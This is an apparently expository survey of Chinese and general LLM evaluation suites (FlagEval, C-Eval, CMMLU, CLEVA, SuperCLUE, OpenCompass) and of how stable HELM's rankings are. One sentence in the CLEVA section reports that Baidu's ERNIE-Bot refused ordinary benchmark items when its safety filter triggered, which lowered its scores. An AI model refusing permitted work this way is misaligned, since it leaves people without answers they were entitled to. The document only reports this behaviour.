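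Even the punctuation in a prompt can affect a model's score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as separators between the solved examples in a prompt. Accuracy on MMLU varied by 18 to 29 points for three small open models, and any of the three could rank first depending on the character. GPT-4o ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. These ranges run from the worst to the best of the 30 characters, including some that no tester would normally choose. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance in GPT-4o's scores. Naming the separator in the prompt improved accuracy, by 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

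The evidence on whether larger models are steadier is mixed. Su and colleagues found no improvement from Llama's 8-billion-parameter version to the 70-billion one, and Karmakar and Chatterjee found no consistent link with size among models of one to eight billion parameters. However, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 50 open models, found that larger models and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive. Unlike the other two studies, it measured how much each combination of words in a question contributes to the model's answer. Most of the important contributions changed substantially between two equivalent prompts, even when the final answer stayed the same.

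## FlagEval, 2023: capability, task and metric as three axes

FlagEval names the capabilities it tests, an idea it takes from CUGE, and measures more than accuracy, an idea it takes from HELM. It also separates each capability from the form of the test. For example, a tester can measure how well a model understands a text both when it picks an answer and when it writes one, and can score both results on several metrics.

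BAAI released FlagEval at its annual conference, along with the Aquila family of text models and an image model called Emu, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models* (Zeng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) dates the launch to 10 June 2023 and lists seven other Chinese benchmarks released between late April and mid-June of that year. On FlagOpen, its GitHub account for open-source software, BAAI describes FlagEval as a system for language, images, audio and combinations of these.

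BAAI therefore published models and a system for judging models in the same release. CUGE's developers had done much the same with CPM-2. The results may still be right, but outsiders need to know the scoring rules to check them, and BAAI's descriptions on GitHub leave out a good deal.

### The three axes

The clearest definitions of the three axes come from the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval*, the page of a 2026 project that uses the same framework. Capability, which the page calls "capacity", is what the tester evaluates. Task is the form of the test, and metric is the way of measuring the result. FlagEval's users can combine a capability, a task and a metric and run that combination. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, contrasts this approach with the usual practice of tying each capability to fixed tasks.

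"Task" has a narrower meaning in FlagEval than in CUGE. In CUGE, Yao and colleagues treat reading comprehension as a task, one level below language understanding. In FlagEval, reading comprehension would be a capability, and the task would be multiple choice or open question answering.

The number of capabilities has grown since the launch. *CLEVA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the paper on a rival Chinese platform, counted FlagEval's datasets and metrics two months after the launch. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, gave fuller figures the following February. The most recent count is from a README, or introductory page, that BAAI put on GitHub in April 2025. It survives in Ecosyste.ms' *FlagEval evaluation platform*.

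| Date and source | Capabilities | Tasks | Metrics | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, Li and colleagues | Not given | Not given | 4 | 22 Chinese datasets |
| February 2024, *Datasets for Large Language Models* | More than 30 | 5 | 4 | 22 evaluation sets with 84,433 questions |
| April 2025, BAAI's README | More than 40 | 5 | 4 categories | More than 20 benchmarks |

Of the 40 capabilities, the README names only reasoning, mathematical skills and task-solving. Task-solving is a strange entry because the scheme is supposed to separate capabilities from tasks. Neither this README nor the older one it replaced lists the other capabilities, the five tasks or the four metric categories.

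The 2023 survey mentions open question answering as a task, and multiple choice is presumably another, since FlagEval's main Chinese datasets use it. Li and colleagues report that BAAI took FlagEval's four metrics from HELM's seven, but they don't say which four. Accuracy is surely one, because multiple-choice questions need it. The other three matter more to a reader, because a result that covered calibration and robustness but not toxicity would be a quite different evaluation from one that covered toxicity but not the other two.

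### Automatic scoring and human judges

FlagEval divides its tests into those that a program can mark and those that need a judgment. BAAI calls the judgments "subjective".

Zeng and colleagues report that the Chinese tests a program can mark are mainly three sets of multiple-choice questions: C-Eval, GaoKao2023 and Chinese_MMLU, a translation of the MMLU questions that HELM uses. The program only has to compare the model's choice with the correct answer. Two of the sets have problems seen in earlier benchmarks. Xu and colleagues had wanted CLUE to use text originally written in Chinese, and a translated exam on American law or history is a poor test of how well a model handles such text. C-Eval existed before FlagEval, so developers could have trained on its questions.

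For open questions, FlagEval uses a dataset called CLCC, the Chinese Linguistics & Cognition Challenge. It has two parts:

| Part | Questions | Who wrote them | Who marks the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLCC-H | 190 | Not stated | People |
| CLCC-G | 550 | GPT-4, with human revision | GPT-4 |

Developers submit their model to the platform, which collects its answers for expert annotators to rate. Zeng and colleagues say that developers must first register and apply, and criticise the Chinese benchmarks of 2023, including FlagEval, for relying exclusively on multiple choice. This criticism overlooks the 740 open questions in FlagEval that they had just described.

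Open questions justify the extra effort because writing an answer takes different skills from picking one. But with only 190 questions, if people judge about half of a model's answers to be correct, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, not counting any disagreement between the judges.

CLCC-G is cheaper to run but raises another problem, because GPT-4 both writes the questions and marks the answers. If GPT-4 is wrong about a Chinese idiom, it may write a question based on the error and then reward models that make the same one. Human revision can catch a bad question, but it does not correct the marks. FlagOpen hoped, according to its README in spring 2024, that AI would make subjective assessment more efficient and more objective. AI marking is clearly more efficient and may be more consistent than marking by a group of people, but it can also repeat the same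 mistake across many answers.

Human judging also fits poorly with the metric axis. Measuring calibration, for instance, requires a probability for each answer, and there is no simple way to get one from a written paragraph. To measure robustness as HELM does, the judges would have to mark every answer again after someone had added typos to the question. If either is among FlagEval's four metrics, few benchmark developers would pay to measure it on the human-judged questions.

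### C-SEM, a test of Chinese semantics

Most of FlagEval's early Chinese datasets came from outside BAAI, but BAAI published C-SEM (also written CSEM) itself. C-SEM tests whether a model understands the meaning of Chinese words and sentences. Version 1.0 has four parts, all classification problems.

| Part | What the model has to classify |
|---|---|
| LLSRC | How words are related in meaning |
| SLSRC | Relations of meaning within or between sentences |
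| SLPWC | Words with several meanings, as used in sentences |
| SLRFC | Figures of speech in sentences |

The Chinese verb *dǎ* shows why words with several meanings deserve their own part. It means "hit" when the object is a person, "make" when it is a phone call and "play" when it is basketball. A model that has learned the dictionary entry may still choose the wrong sense in a sentence. Such a model would do well on LLSRC and badly on SLPWC, so testing words and sentences separately can reveal the problem.

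All four parts of C-SEM concern meaning, which makes it more coherent than CUGE's mixed group for word- and sentence-level understanding. A low average on C-SEM therefore has fewer possible explanations.

A classification answer in C-SEM shows only what the model chose, and a model could choose correctly because it had seen the same example sentence in training. FlagOpen therefore overstates what C-SEM tests when it describes it as examining a model's "thinking" process in understanding semantics. C-SEM also covers only one form of test, so it can show that a model recognises a metaphor but not that it would use one sensibly in an essay. Testing that in FlagEval's scheme would require a second task for the same capability.

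BAAI planned to add more kinds of semantic knowledge in later versions of C-SEM and to include them in the FlagEval platform. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, that version of the repository last changed in April 2024, when C-SEM was still at version 1.0.

### 800 combinations

FlagEval has 40 capabilities, five tasks and four metric categories, which give 40 × 5 × 4 = 800 possible combinations. The figure of 800 in BAAI's 2025 README refers to the models FlagEval covers, not these combinations.

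*Datasets for Large Language Models* says FlagEval has "over 600 sub-dimensions". The survey does not explain the number, but it appears to come from multiplying the three axes, since 30 × 5 × 4 is 600. If so, it counts every possible combination of capability, task and metric, whether or not BAAI had a test for it.

In early 2024 FlagEval had 22 evaluation sets. If each set covered one pair of capability and task, and BAAI applied all four metrics to each, they would fill 88 of the 600 combinations, or 15%. The true figure could be higher, because a large exam can be split by subject and assigned to several capabilities. Filling all 600 would require data for 150 pairs, or about seven per set.

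FlagEval has enough questions in total, since 84,433 spread evenly would give each capability-task pair about 563. But it has far fewer questions that need a judge than multiple-choice ones. If CLCC's 190 human-judged questions were divided evenly among all 30 capabilities, each capability would get about six, and a single answer would change its score by about 16 points.

Some combinations, such as the toxicity of single-letter answers, would also be meaningless however much data BAAI collected. Liang and colleagues listed HELM's 14 empty cells and explained why they were empty. BAAI's READMEs contain no such list and do not state how many of FlagEval's combinations have data or published results.

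Filling even the sensible combinations would take a lot of work. Suppose one of the five tasks is open question answering, and people mark 100 answers for each of 40 capabilities. That is 4,000 judgments per model, or 3.2 million for 800 models. With 100 questions per capability, each score would still have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

Li and colleagues criticised the platform in 2023 for poor coverage of some important tasks and said it needed more datasets and metrics. They were promoting a competitor with 84 datasets, but the arithmetic supports their criticism. Each added capability creates more combinations to test, so coverage gets worse unless the data grow at the same rate. The number of possible combinations rose by a third between the 2024 and 2025 counts.

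### From separate results to an overall score

Ranking models on a suite with three axes takes more decisions than ranking them on CUGE. The suite has to combine scores across the forms in which it tests each capability, across metrics and finally across capabilities. Neither README gives a formula for this.

An invented example shows how much the formula matters. A model answers 80% of 1,000 multiple-choice reading questions correctly, and the judges accept 50% of its answers to 50 open reading questions.

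| Rule for the reading score | Result |
|---|---|
| Every question counts equally | 79 |
| Every task counts equally | 65 |
| Multiple choice only, because nobody has judged the open answers | 80 |

The open questions barely affect the score if every question has equal weight, but 50 answers decide half of it if every task does. FlagEval would apply the third rule by accident if it averaged whatever results a model had. If tasks counted equally, a model that had not been through human judging would then score 15 points higher than an identical model that had. Empty combinations can therefore distort a ranking as well as leave gaps in a profile.

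BAAI's own model developers used simpler summaries. *Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares BAAI's 34-billion-parameter model with its rivals by average score on 21 datasets. The developers tracked the model's progress during training by its scores on HELM and another general test suite, and ran both subjective and objective tests on the chat version. This shows that people who have to make decisions about a model still want one number, though it is not evidence of how the FlagEval platform calculates its rankings. *FlagEvalMM* (2025) reports that BAAI later used capability frameworks to rank models for images and video.

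### One dataset in three structures

C³, CUGE's reading test for learners of Chinese, allows a direct comparison of the three designs. HELM tested only English in 2022, so its version here is hypothetical, as is FlagEval's. Suppose two models have the following invented results on C³ and on a set of open questions about the same texts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: accuracy | 86 | 84 |
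| Multiple choice: calibration error (lower is better) | 20 | 6 |
| Multiple choice: robustness to typos | 70 | 80 |
| Open questions: answers judged correct | 60 | 75 |

**CUGE** would use only the accuracy figures, as part of its score for discourse-level understanding. Model A would rank slightly higher.

The advantage of this design is that the result becomes part of a profile of seven named scores. A reader can quickly see that a model is, for instance, good at understanding texts and weak at mathematics. Someone comparing general-purpose models may need little more. The full version also has a second reading dataset, GCRC. If Model A led on both datasets, the claim that it reads better would be more convincing.

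But CUGE does not measure whether Model A's probabilities indicate when it is likely to be wrong, or how well it handles typing errors. If a company wanted to send doubtful answers to its staff and relied on the CUGE score, it would choose Model A, whose probabilities are less reliable.

**HELM** would treat C³ as a scenario whose task is question answering, whose domain is texts and dialogues for learners, and whose language is Chinese. It would report the first three rows of the table, along with fairness and efficiency. Model B now looks like the better choice for many purposes. Its accuracy is two points lower, but its calibration error is 14 points lower and its robustness score is ten points higher. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes exposing such trade-offs as HELM's key insight.

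HELM leaves open how far the result extends beyond C³. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) raises this objection about HELM's sentiment analysis, which is tested intensively but on only one dataset, the IMDB film reviews. The paper calls this evaluation "narrow but very dense". A high score might mean that a model recognises sentiment in general, but the reviews might also be easy, or the model might have specialised in similar items. Likewise, five metrics on C³ would describe in detail how a model handles exam questions for language learners, but would not show whether it could read other texts, such as a rental contract.

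*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* has a related complaint, which is that HELM collects existing datasets and does not systematically cover the capabilities within a field.

FlagEval could report all four rows if its metrics include calibration and robustness. C³ would provide results for the reading comprehension capability on a multiple-choice task, and the open questions would add another task for the same capability.

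Only this design shows that Model A's lead depends on having options to choose from. Any model's score drops on open questions partly because it can no longer guess from a list. A model that can answer 75% of four-option questions without seeing the options, and guesses the rest, should score about 81% on multiple choice, which is close to Model B's 84%. By the same calculation Model A should score 70%, but it scores 86%. A developer could then check whether Model A is eliminating implausible options without having understood the text, or understands the text but words its answers badly.

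This comparison is weakened, however, because the two tasks differ in how they are marked as well as in form. A strict judge could produce Model A's 60% by rejecting correct but incomplete answers. A task label such as multiple choice also does not specify the prompt. HELM's first results showed that a model's score on multiple-choice questions can change by almost 50 points depending on whether the options are presented together or separately. CLEVA makes prompts one of its three axes, but FlagEval has no separate axis for them.

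The bigger difficulty is that C³ contains no open questions. Someone would have to write them, or remove the answer options from existing questions, and then pay for the marking. Until then, the fourth row stays blank, and FlagEval's result for C³ is a HELM result with fewer metrics and a capability label. The three-axis design offers both CUGE's profile and HELM's trade-offs, but only for the combinations of capability, task and metric that someone has filled in.

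### Questions that need several capabilities

Suppose a customer in a reading-test dialogue buys three tickets at 40 yuan each and hands over 200 yuan. The question asks how much change the customer gets. To answer "80 yuan", a model has to understand the dialogue and do the arithmetic.

In CUGE, a miscalculation would lower only the reading score. HELM avoids this problem in its core scenarios because it doesn't present their scores as measures of particular capabilities. A wrong answer counts only as a failure in a question-answering scenario, and a reader who wants to know why the model failed has to consult the targeted scenarios, which try to test skills separately.

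FlagEval's axes would allow a question to carry two capability labels, but the READMEs do not explain whether its language questions can count under several capabilities. BAAI has done detailed labelling for ImageEval-prompt, its collection of prompts for testing image generators. Annotators labelled 1,963 prompts by entities, styles and details, with 11 subdivisions, and a third party settled disagreements.

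Giving a question two labels may not show which capability a model lacks. In a hypothetical test of 100 dialogue questions, 20 also need arithmetic. Model C interprets every dialogue correctly but miscalculates those 20. Model D calculates correctly but misreads a number in the same 20. For example, it reads the ticket price as 14 yuan and answers "158 yuan". Both models get the same 80 questions right, so their scores are identical under each label.

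| Scoring rule | Model C: reading | Model C: arithmetic | Model D: reading | Model D: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label: all questions count as reading | 80 | – | 80 | – |
| Two labels: 20 questions also count as arithmetic | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Separate checks for each capability | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

With two labels, each mistake counts against both capabilities, so the models look identical even though they have opposite weaknesses. The two scores also become correlated simply because they share questions, which would mislead anyone testing whether reading and arithmetic are distinct capabilities.

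*InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for interactive assistants, lists the capabilities each task requires and has one or more checks for each capability. It scores these checks separately from task completion. An assistant can therefore fail a task and still pass some of its checks, and completing a task does not prove that the assistant has every listed capability.

A capability score in *InteractiveWorld* is the number of passed checks divided by the number of required checks, pooled over all tasks, so tasks with more checks count for more. If an assistant passes all four reading checks in one task and fails the only one in another, it scores 80% on reading, whereas averaging the two tasks would give 50%. CUGE makes the same kind of choice when it averages in layers, and in both suites the choice can change a ranking.

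The method needs evidence of the intermediate steps, which a multiple-choice answer doesn't show because it is a single letter. To apply the method to the ticket question, a tester could first ask for the price and the amount paid, and then for the change. But the extra questions would reveal which numbers matter and make the original question easier. The tester could instead ask the model to write out its working. This leaves the question unchanged, but a person or another model would have to mark each step, whereas a program can mark a multiple-choice answer.

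## Other Chinese suites from 2023: school exams, platforms and a Chinese counterpart to HELM

FlagEval uses both a translation of MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Huang, Bai and colleagues argue in *C-EVAL* (2023) that even a flawless translation of an English test is not enough, because a model for Chinese users has to know about Chinese history, culture and law, while English benchmarks favour the countries that produce them. Several teams released suites in 2023 that used more Chinese material, but they organised them differently, so the same dataset can count as "knowledge" in one suite and "language" in another.

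### What a Chinese test needs

The most common source of questions is exams written in China. Some questions use a format typical of Chinese exams, with several numbered statements and answer options that combine them. *CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four statements about the force that drives wind from high to low pressure, where the correct option is "134", meaning statements 1, 3 and 4. Without solved examples, GPT-4 got 51.1% of such questions right, compared with 69.7% of the others.

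Some questions in Chinese suites do not test knowledge specific to China, however. The C-Eval paper's sample questions include one about income inequality and one about mixing an acid with an alkali, both of which would have the same answer in any language.

Classical Chinese is harder to replace with a translation. CLEVA, a platform from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai AI Laboratory, takes its classical items from CCPM, the poetry-matching dataset that CUGE also uses. One item describes steady rain in the mountains that has just begun to let up. The model must choose among four five-character lines about rain clearing. The lines differ only in small details, such as whether the rain is cold or fell overnight.

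Local law and culture need their own questions too. CMMLU has subjects such as Chinese driving rules and Chinese food culture, and C-Eval includes the qualification exams for lawyers and tour guides. CLEVA tests idioms with items from ChID. One item has a sentence about what a person must become to succeed. Its wrong options include "embroidered pillow", an idiom for someone who looks good but lacks substance, so a model that knows only the literal meaning would have to guess.

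CLEVA also tests whether models can convert between Chinese characters and pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters. Li and colleagues include this task because songwriters need rhymes and because people disguise offensive words with others that sound similar. CLEVA scores answers against a reference using BLEU, but the reference in the paper's own example spells the common particle 的 as *dí* where the sentence calls for *de*, so a model that gave the correct pronunciation would lose points.

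Word boundaries can also affect scores. Chinese has no spaces between words, and metrics such as F1 count shared words, so two suites that split text differently could give the same answer very different marks. For example, the correct answer might be 北京大学 (Peking University) when a model returns only 北京 (Beijing). If the scoring program treats the university's name as one word, the two answers share no words and F1 is zero. If it splits the name into "Beijing" and "university", they share one word and F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 67%. A similar problem arises in measuring how well models predict ordinary text, because models split text into different units. CLEVA avoids it by measuring prediction error per byte.

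### C-Eval and CMMLU: exams sorted by subject

C-Eval and CMMLU follow MMLU's format, with four options per question and accuracy as the only metric. They group questions by subject and don't label the capability each one tests.

| | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 13,948 | Just over 11,500 |
| Subjects | 52 | 67 |
| Science, technology and mathematics subjects | 20 | 17 |
| Answers to the test questions | Private | Public |
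| GPT-4 in 2023, with five solved examples | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| ChatGPT in 2023, with five solved examples | 54.4% | 55.5% |

C-Eval also sorts its subjects into four levels: middle school (1,409 questions), high school (1,594), college (6,249) and professional (4,696). These levels could show where a model begins to fail, which Jing and colleagues found missing in CUGE. But the overall score is an average over 52 subjects, and the 25 college subjects make up almost half of it.

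Both teams tried to avoid questions that models had already seen. Questions from China's national exams circulate widely online, so Huang and colleagues mostly used mock exams, taken from PDF and Word files. They also got permission to use about 2,000 questions from a website that does not offer them freely. The CMMLU team paid four people to collect questions from mock exams, quiz shows and other sources, and more than 80% of the questions came from PDFs. A check of 5% of the questions suggested that about 2% of the dataset had a wrong or missing answer. The two collections share only 74 questions word for word, but this comparison would miss reworded duplicates.

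The first results supported the case for local questions. On C-Eval without solved examples, GLM-130B from Tsinghua trailed ChatGPT by 12.3 points in science and mathematics but by only 1.1 in the humanities. CMMLU showed a similar pattern for Baichuan2-13B, the best Chinese model tested, which trailed GPT-4 by 17 points in science and mathematics and by less than three in subjects specific to China. It beat GPT-4 in eight subjects, six of which were specific to China. The other two, arts and philosophy, had a strong Chinese element. A translated MMLU would not have shown most of this. Both models did only slightly better than guessing on ancient Chinese.

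These results are now out of date. LLM Reference's *C-Eval*, a page that tracks published scores, lists 19 models with scores from 42.8% to 92.8%. DeepSeek reported the highest score, for R1-Zero, a model it described in January 2025. C-Eval can therefore still separate weak models from strong ones, but the best models already had little room to improve on it almost two years ago. With 12,342 test questions, the margin of error at 92.8% is only about half a point, so wrong answer keys and leaked questions make the best models harder to compare than chance does. If C-Eval has about as many errors as CMMLU, they could account for two of the seven points between the highest score and 100%.

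### CLEVA: HELM's methods in Chinese

Li and colleagues took much of CLEVA's structure from HELM. CLEVA has 20 tasks that test individual abilities and 11 that test applications such as summarisation and customer dialogue. Together they contain 370,000 test items, a third of them new. CLEVA keeps HELM's seven metric categories and adds diversity, which measures how varied a model's wording is, and privacy, which measures the share of outputs that contain personal information.

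CLEVA's main change from HELM is to use several prompts per test set, about four on average, instead of a single standard one. It reports the average, best and worst results across these prompts, along with the spread. A company that plans to improve its prompts can look at the best result, but the worst matters more if its customers will write their own.

Li and colleagues also adapted HELM's alterations to Chinese. To test robustness, CLEVA replaces some words with others that have the same pinyin apart from tone, similar to the errors people make when typing in pinyin. It also swaps characters and substitutes synonyms. To test fairness, it converts questions to traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, or to Cantonese.

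CLEVA's fairness results were more informative than HELM's. In HELM, fairness and accuracy ranked models in much the same order, but in CLEVA most models ranked differently on the two, probably because many had seen few traditional characters in training. This is useful for anyone serving users in Taiwan, but it doesn't show how a model treats men and women, which the fairness column also covers.

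Other columns need more caution. GPT-4 came first in accuracy among the 23 models but near the bottom on gender bias, where most open models did well. Li and colleagues attribute this to the open models' shorter answers, which have less room for biased wording. A model could therefore improve its bias score by writing less. The low rank of Baidu's ERNIE-Bot partly reflects refusals, because some datasets triggered its safety filter and the invalid responses lowered its results.

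To counter contamination, CLEVA draws a new test set for each round from about nine million queries, which it generates by varying the prompts and wording of its 370,000 items. It adjusts the sample size for each task so that any two models have at least a 70% chance of being ranked in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The first round used 6.43% of the data.

How much protection this gives depends on what is sampled. There are about 24 queries for each item. If a round drew 6.43% of all queries at random, about 80% of the items would appear in it at least once:

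1 − (1 − 0.0643)²⁴ ≈ 0.80

The next round would then mostly repeat earlier questions in new wording. Sampling whole items would be much safer, since each round would expose only about 6% of them. With either method, the developer could record the questions, because CLEVA sends them to the developer's own interface. Two thirds of the items also come from datasets that were already public, and no sampling method can undo any earlier training on those.

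### SuperCLUE: capabilities taken from users' questions

SuperCLUE, from the organisation that made CLUE, bases its categories on what people ask chatbots. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. After studying the questions, they settled on ten capabilities, including small talk and role-playing, which probably would not have come from a school syllabus or a research conference.

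SuperCLUE includes 30 open questions for each of ten capabilities and a follow-up to each question, making 600 in total. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's, and a model's score is the share of comparisons it won or tied. SuperCLUE also includes multiple-choice versions of the 300 opening questions, so it tests each capability in two forms. FlagEval allows the same by separating capability from task.

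Seven of the eight Chinese models scored between 55.7% and 60.7% on multiple choice, but between 22.0% and 57.9% on the open questions. Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan and 360's model, for instance, differed by 0.3 points on multiple choice and by 27 on open questions. With 300 questions, the margin of error on the multiple-choice scores is almost six points either way, so most of these models were impossible to tell apart by those scores.

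GPT-4 judged the answers to the open questions and was also one of the models being compared. It won or tied 94.6% of its comparisons. People who marked a sample of the answers broadly agreed with its judgements (a correlation of 0.80 between average win rates), which supports the general ranking but does not rule out that GPT-4 favoured its own style.

Xu and colleagues concluded that open and multiple-choice questions together predict users' votes best. The correlation with the votes was 0.80 for multiple choice, 0.90 for the follow-up questions and 0.94 for a mixture of the two. This evidence is weak because the published scores reproduce these correlations only for the five Chinese models that had user votes. The researchers also chose the mixture's weights to fit those five models, so the mixture could not have correlated less with the votes than the follow-up questions alone.

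### OpenCompass: a platform for other people's tests

OpenCompass, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is mainly software for testing models on existing datasets. In 2023 Li and colleagues counted 53 public datasets on it and criticised it for measuring only accuracy. Its developers now say it covers more than 100 datasets for knowledge, reasoning, coding, safety and other capabilities, and it can also run tests that combine text and images.

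Its scoring has changed too, as Cao, Chen and colleagues describe in *OpenCompass* (2026). Fixed rules can mark a multiple-choice answer or a formula, and a second language model can judge answers that are harder to check. In one mode that combines the two, the rules mark every answer first, and the second model judges only those the rules rejected. This saves money and allows the second model to accept correct answers that the rules rejected for their unexpected format. Such wrongful rejections badly distorted some of the prompt studies described earlier.

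However, the combination can only raise a score. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct and the rules recognise 50 of them. The judge accepts nine of the ten correct answers that the rules missed, but also two of the 40 wrong ones. The final score is 61, much closer than 50 to the correct score of 60. But if the rules had accepted some wrong answers, the judge would not have rechecked them.

OpenCompass's academic leaderboard is much simpler than the platform. As described in the 2026 paper, it ranks models by their plain average on six tests: IFEval (following instructions), Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench (programming). It doesn't include C-Eval or CMMLU, and none of the six tests was designed to test Chinese.

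This ranking also has the weighting problem of the older flat benchmarks. AIME scores vary by 81 points among the models listed, while MMLU-Pro scores vary by 26, so competition mathematics counts about three times as much as broad academic knowledge.

### Different lists, different leaders

The general suites use different lists of capabilities. The shortest is in the *General Language Capability Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school.

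| Suite | Main headings |
|---|---|
| CLEVA | Language, knowledge, reasoning, harms, others; applications separately |
| SuperCLUE | Semantic understanding, small talk, contextual dialogue, creation, knowledge, code, logic and reasoning, calculation, role-playing, safety |
| OpenCompass, 2026 paper | Knowledge, reasoning, computation, science, language, code, long texts, others |
| HKU Business School | Language proficiency, disciplinary expertise, safety and responsibility |

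The Hong Kong framework has no main heading for reasoning. It puts logical reasoning under basic language ability, with translation and summarisation, and mathematics under disciplinary expertise, with history and law. A model that is weak at logic would therefore lose points for language, whereas in SuperCLUE the weakness would appear under its own heading.

The framework gives safety more prominence than the others. It covers openly malicious requests and disguised ones, such as asking the model to play a villain. According to HKU Business School's *General Language Capability Evaluation Datasets*, its Chinese school questions come mainly from the latest secondary-school entrance exams. Huang and colleagues had avoided official national exams for fear of leaks. Using recent exams reduces that risk, but only for models trained before the exams took place. Some of the university questions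 are translated from English, a practice that C-Eval's makers rejected.

The suites also classify individual datasets differently. *Dataset Statistics*, the list in OpenCompass' documentation, puts the 2024 AIME problems under "examination", while the project's own paper puts AIME under "computation". *Supported Datasets*, in the documentation of another evaluation tool, EvalScope, seems to preserve an older OpenCompass list with further differences.

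| Dataset | What the model has to do | One heading | Another heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChID | Choose the idiom that fills a gap | Knowledge (CLEVA) | Language (OpenCompass) |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | Knowledge (HELM) | Reasoning (OpenCompass) |
| ARC | Answer school science questions | Reasoning (OpenCompass) | Examination (EvalScope) |
| RACE | Answer exam questions about a text | Examination (OpenCompass) | Reading comprehension (EvalScope) |
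| ReCoRD | Fill a gap using a news text | Understanding (OpenCompass) | Commonsense reasoning (EvalScope) |

Most of these choices are defensible. Filling a gap with an idiom requires knowing the idiom and understanding the sentence. RACE appears under "examination" because its questions come from exams, although "reading comprehension" would describe the task. Other choices are harder to justify. For example, the OpenCompass paper counts MMLU as a test of knowledge but its translation into 14 languages as a test of language, although the questions are the same.

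Conversely, the same label sometimes covers different skills. In HELM's disinformation test, the model writes headlines for a false claim, but in CLEVA's it judges whether a claim is true. A high score on CLEVA's test shows that a model is good at checking facts, while persuasive headlines in HELM's are a sign of danger.

These differences can affect which model leads in "reasoning". On the OpenCompass leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B-Thinking both score 6.04% on Humanity's Last Exam, the only one of the six tests that Cao and colleagues list under reasoning. They count GPQA as knowledge and AIME as computation, but all three could reasonably be classed as reasoning tests.

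| Tests counted as reasoning | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.0 | 6.0 | Tie |
| Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA | 37.1 | 35.3 | GPT-4.1 by 1.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam and AIME | 20.7 | 43.0 | Qwen by 22.3 |

Agreement on a label would not be enough to settle such claims, because the form of the test matters as well. SuperCLUE has a single category called "logic and reasoning", yet a different Chinese model leads it in each of the suite's three parts:

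| Logic and reasoning in SuperCLUE, 2023 | Ziya-13B | Wenxin Yiyan | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: correct answers | 40.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Open questions: wins and ties, judged by GPT-4 | 28.0% | 70.6% | 34.8% |
| Users' votes: wins and ties | 76.0% | Not tested | 95.5% |

Ziya's lead on multiple choice amounts to one question out of 30. MiniMax's result may also rest on few votes, since 21 wins or ties out of 22 would give 95.5%. Each of the three developers could still have advertised its model as the best Chinese model for reasoning and cited SuperCLUE as evidence.

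## How stable are the rankings? Studies of mean win rate, sample size and cost from 2023

Adding a weaker model to HELM's rankings by mean win rate can change another model's place, even when that model's answers stay the same. Since 2023, researchers have studied how much choices such as which models to include affect rankings, and how many test questions a suite could drop. They found that HELM has far more questions than it needs to rank models, but too few scenarios to show which of two similar models is better.

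### Mean win rate

A model's win rate on a scenario is the share of the other models that it beats there. HELM averages this over the scenarios:

mean win rate = (1/S) × Σₛ (rivals beaten on scenario s) / (M − 1)

Here S is the number of scenarios and M the number of models. Win rates avoid the problem that CUGE tried to solve by dividing by a baseline, because a win on BLEU counts as much as a win on accuracy. But a lead of 0.1 points also counts as much as a lead of 40, and a high win rate shows only that a model is better than the others, not that it is good.

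The result also depends on which other models are in the list. Suppose Model A beats Model B on one scenario and B beats A on another. Both have a mean win rate of 0.50. Then someone adds Model C:

| | Scenario 1 (order A, C, B) | Scenario 2 (order B, A, C) | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.25 |

A now leads B by 0.75 to 0.50, because A beats the newcomer on both scenarios and B beats it on only one.

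*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, a 2023 study by a team at IBM Research, reports a case from HELM in which the two leading models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and a large Cohere model, swapped places depending on whether the ranking included a smaller Cohere model. The IBM team expects this to be common because developers now release most models in several sizes. These versions tend to have the same strengths, so the largest beats the smaller ones on almost every scenario, while its rivals beat them only on some.

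In principle, a developer could exploit this by submitting many copies of a model, each with one extra mistake per scenario. Leaving out results would be easier. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three scenarios averages 0.6. If nobody runs it on the third scenario, it averages 0.9 and ranks above a model with a win rate of 0.8 on all three.

### Scenarios matter more than questions

The IBM team analysed HELM's published scores for 37 models on 16 core scenarios, which consist of 40 datasets (called subscenarios) and about 65,000 questions. Running the full set for one model can cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 GPU hours. The team wanted to know which parts of the evaluation affect the ranking.

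It introduced a measure for this called DIoR (Decision Impact on Reliability). To test the choice of scenarios, for example, the team drew 16 scenarios at random from HELM's 16, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again. They did this 1,000 times and measured how similar each new ranking was to the original. DIoR is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that similarity. The team treated values of at least 0.95 as reliable.

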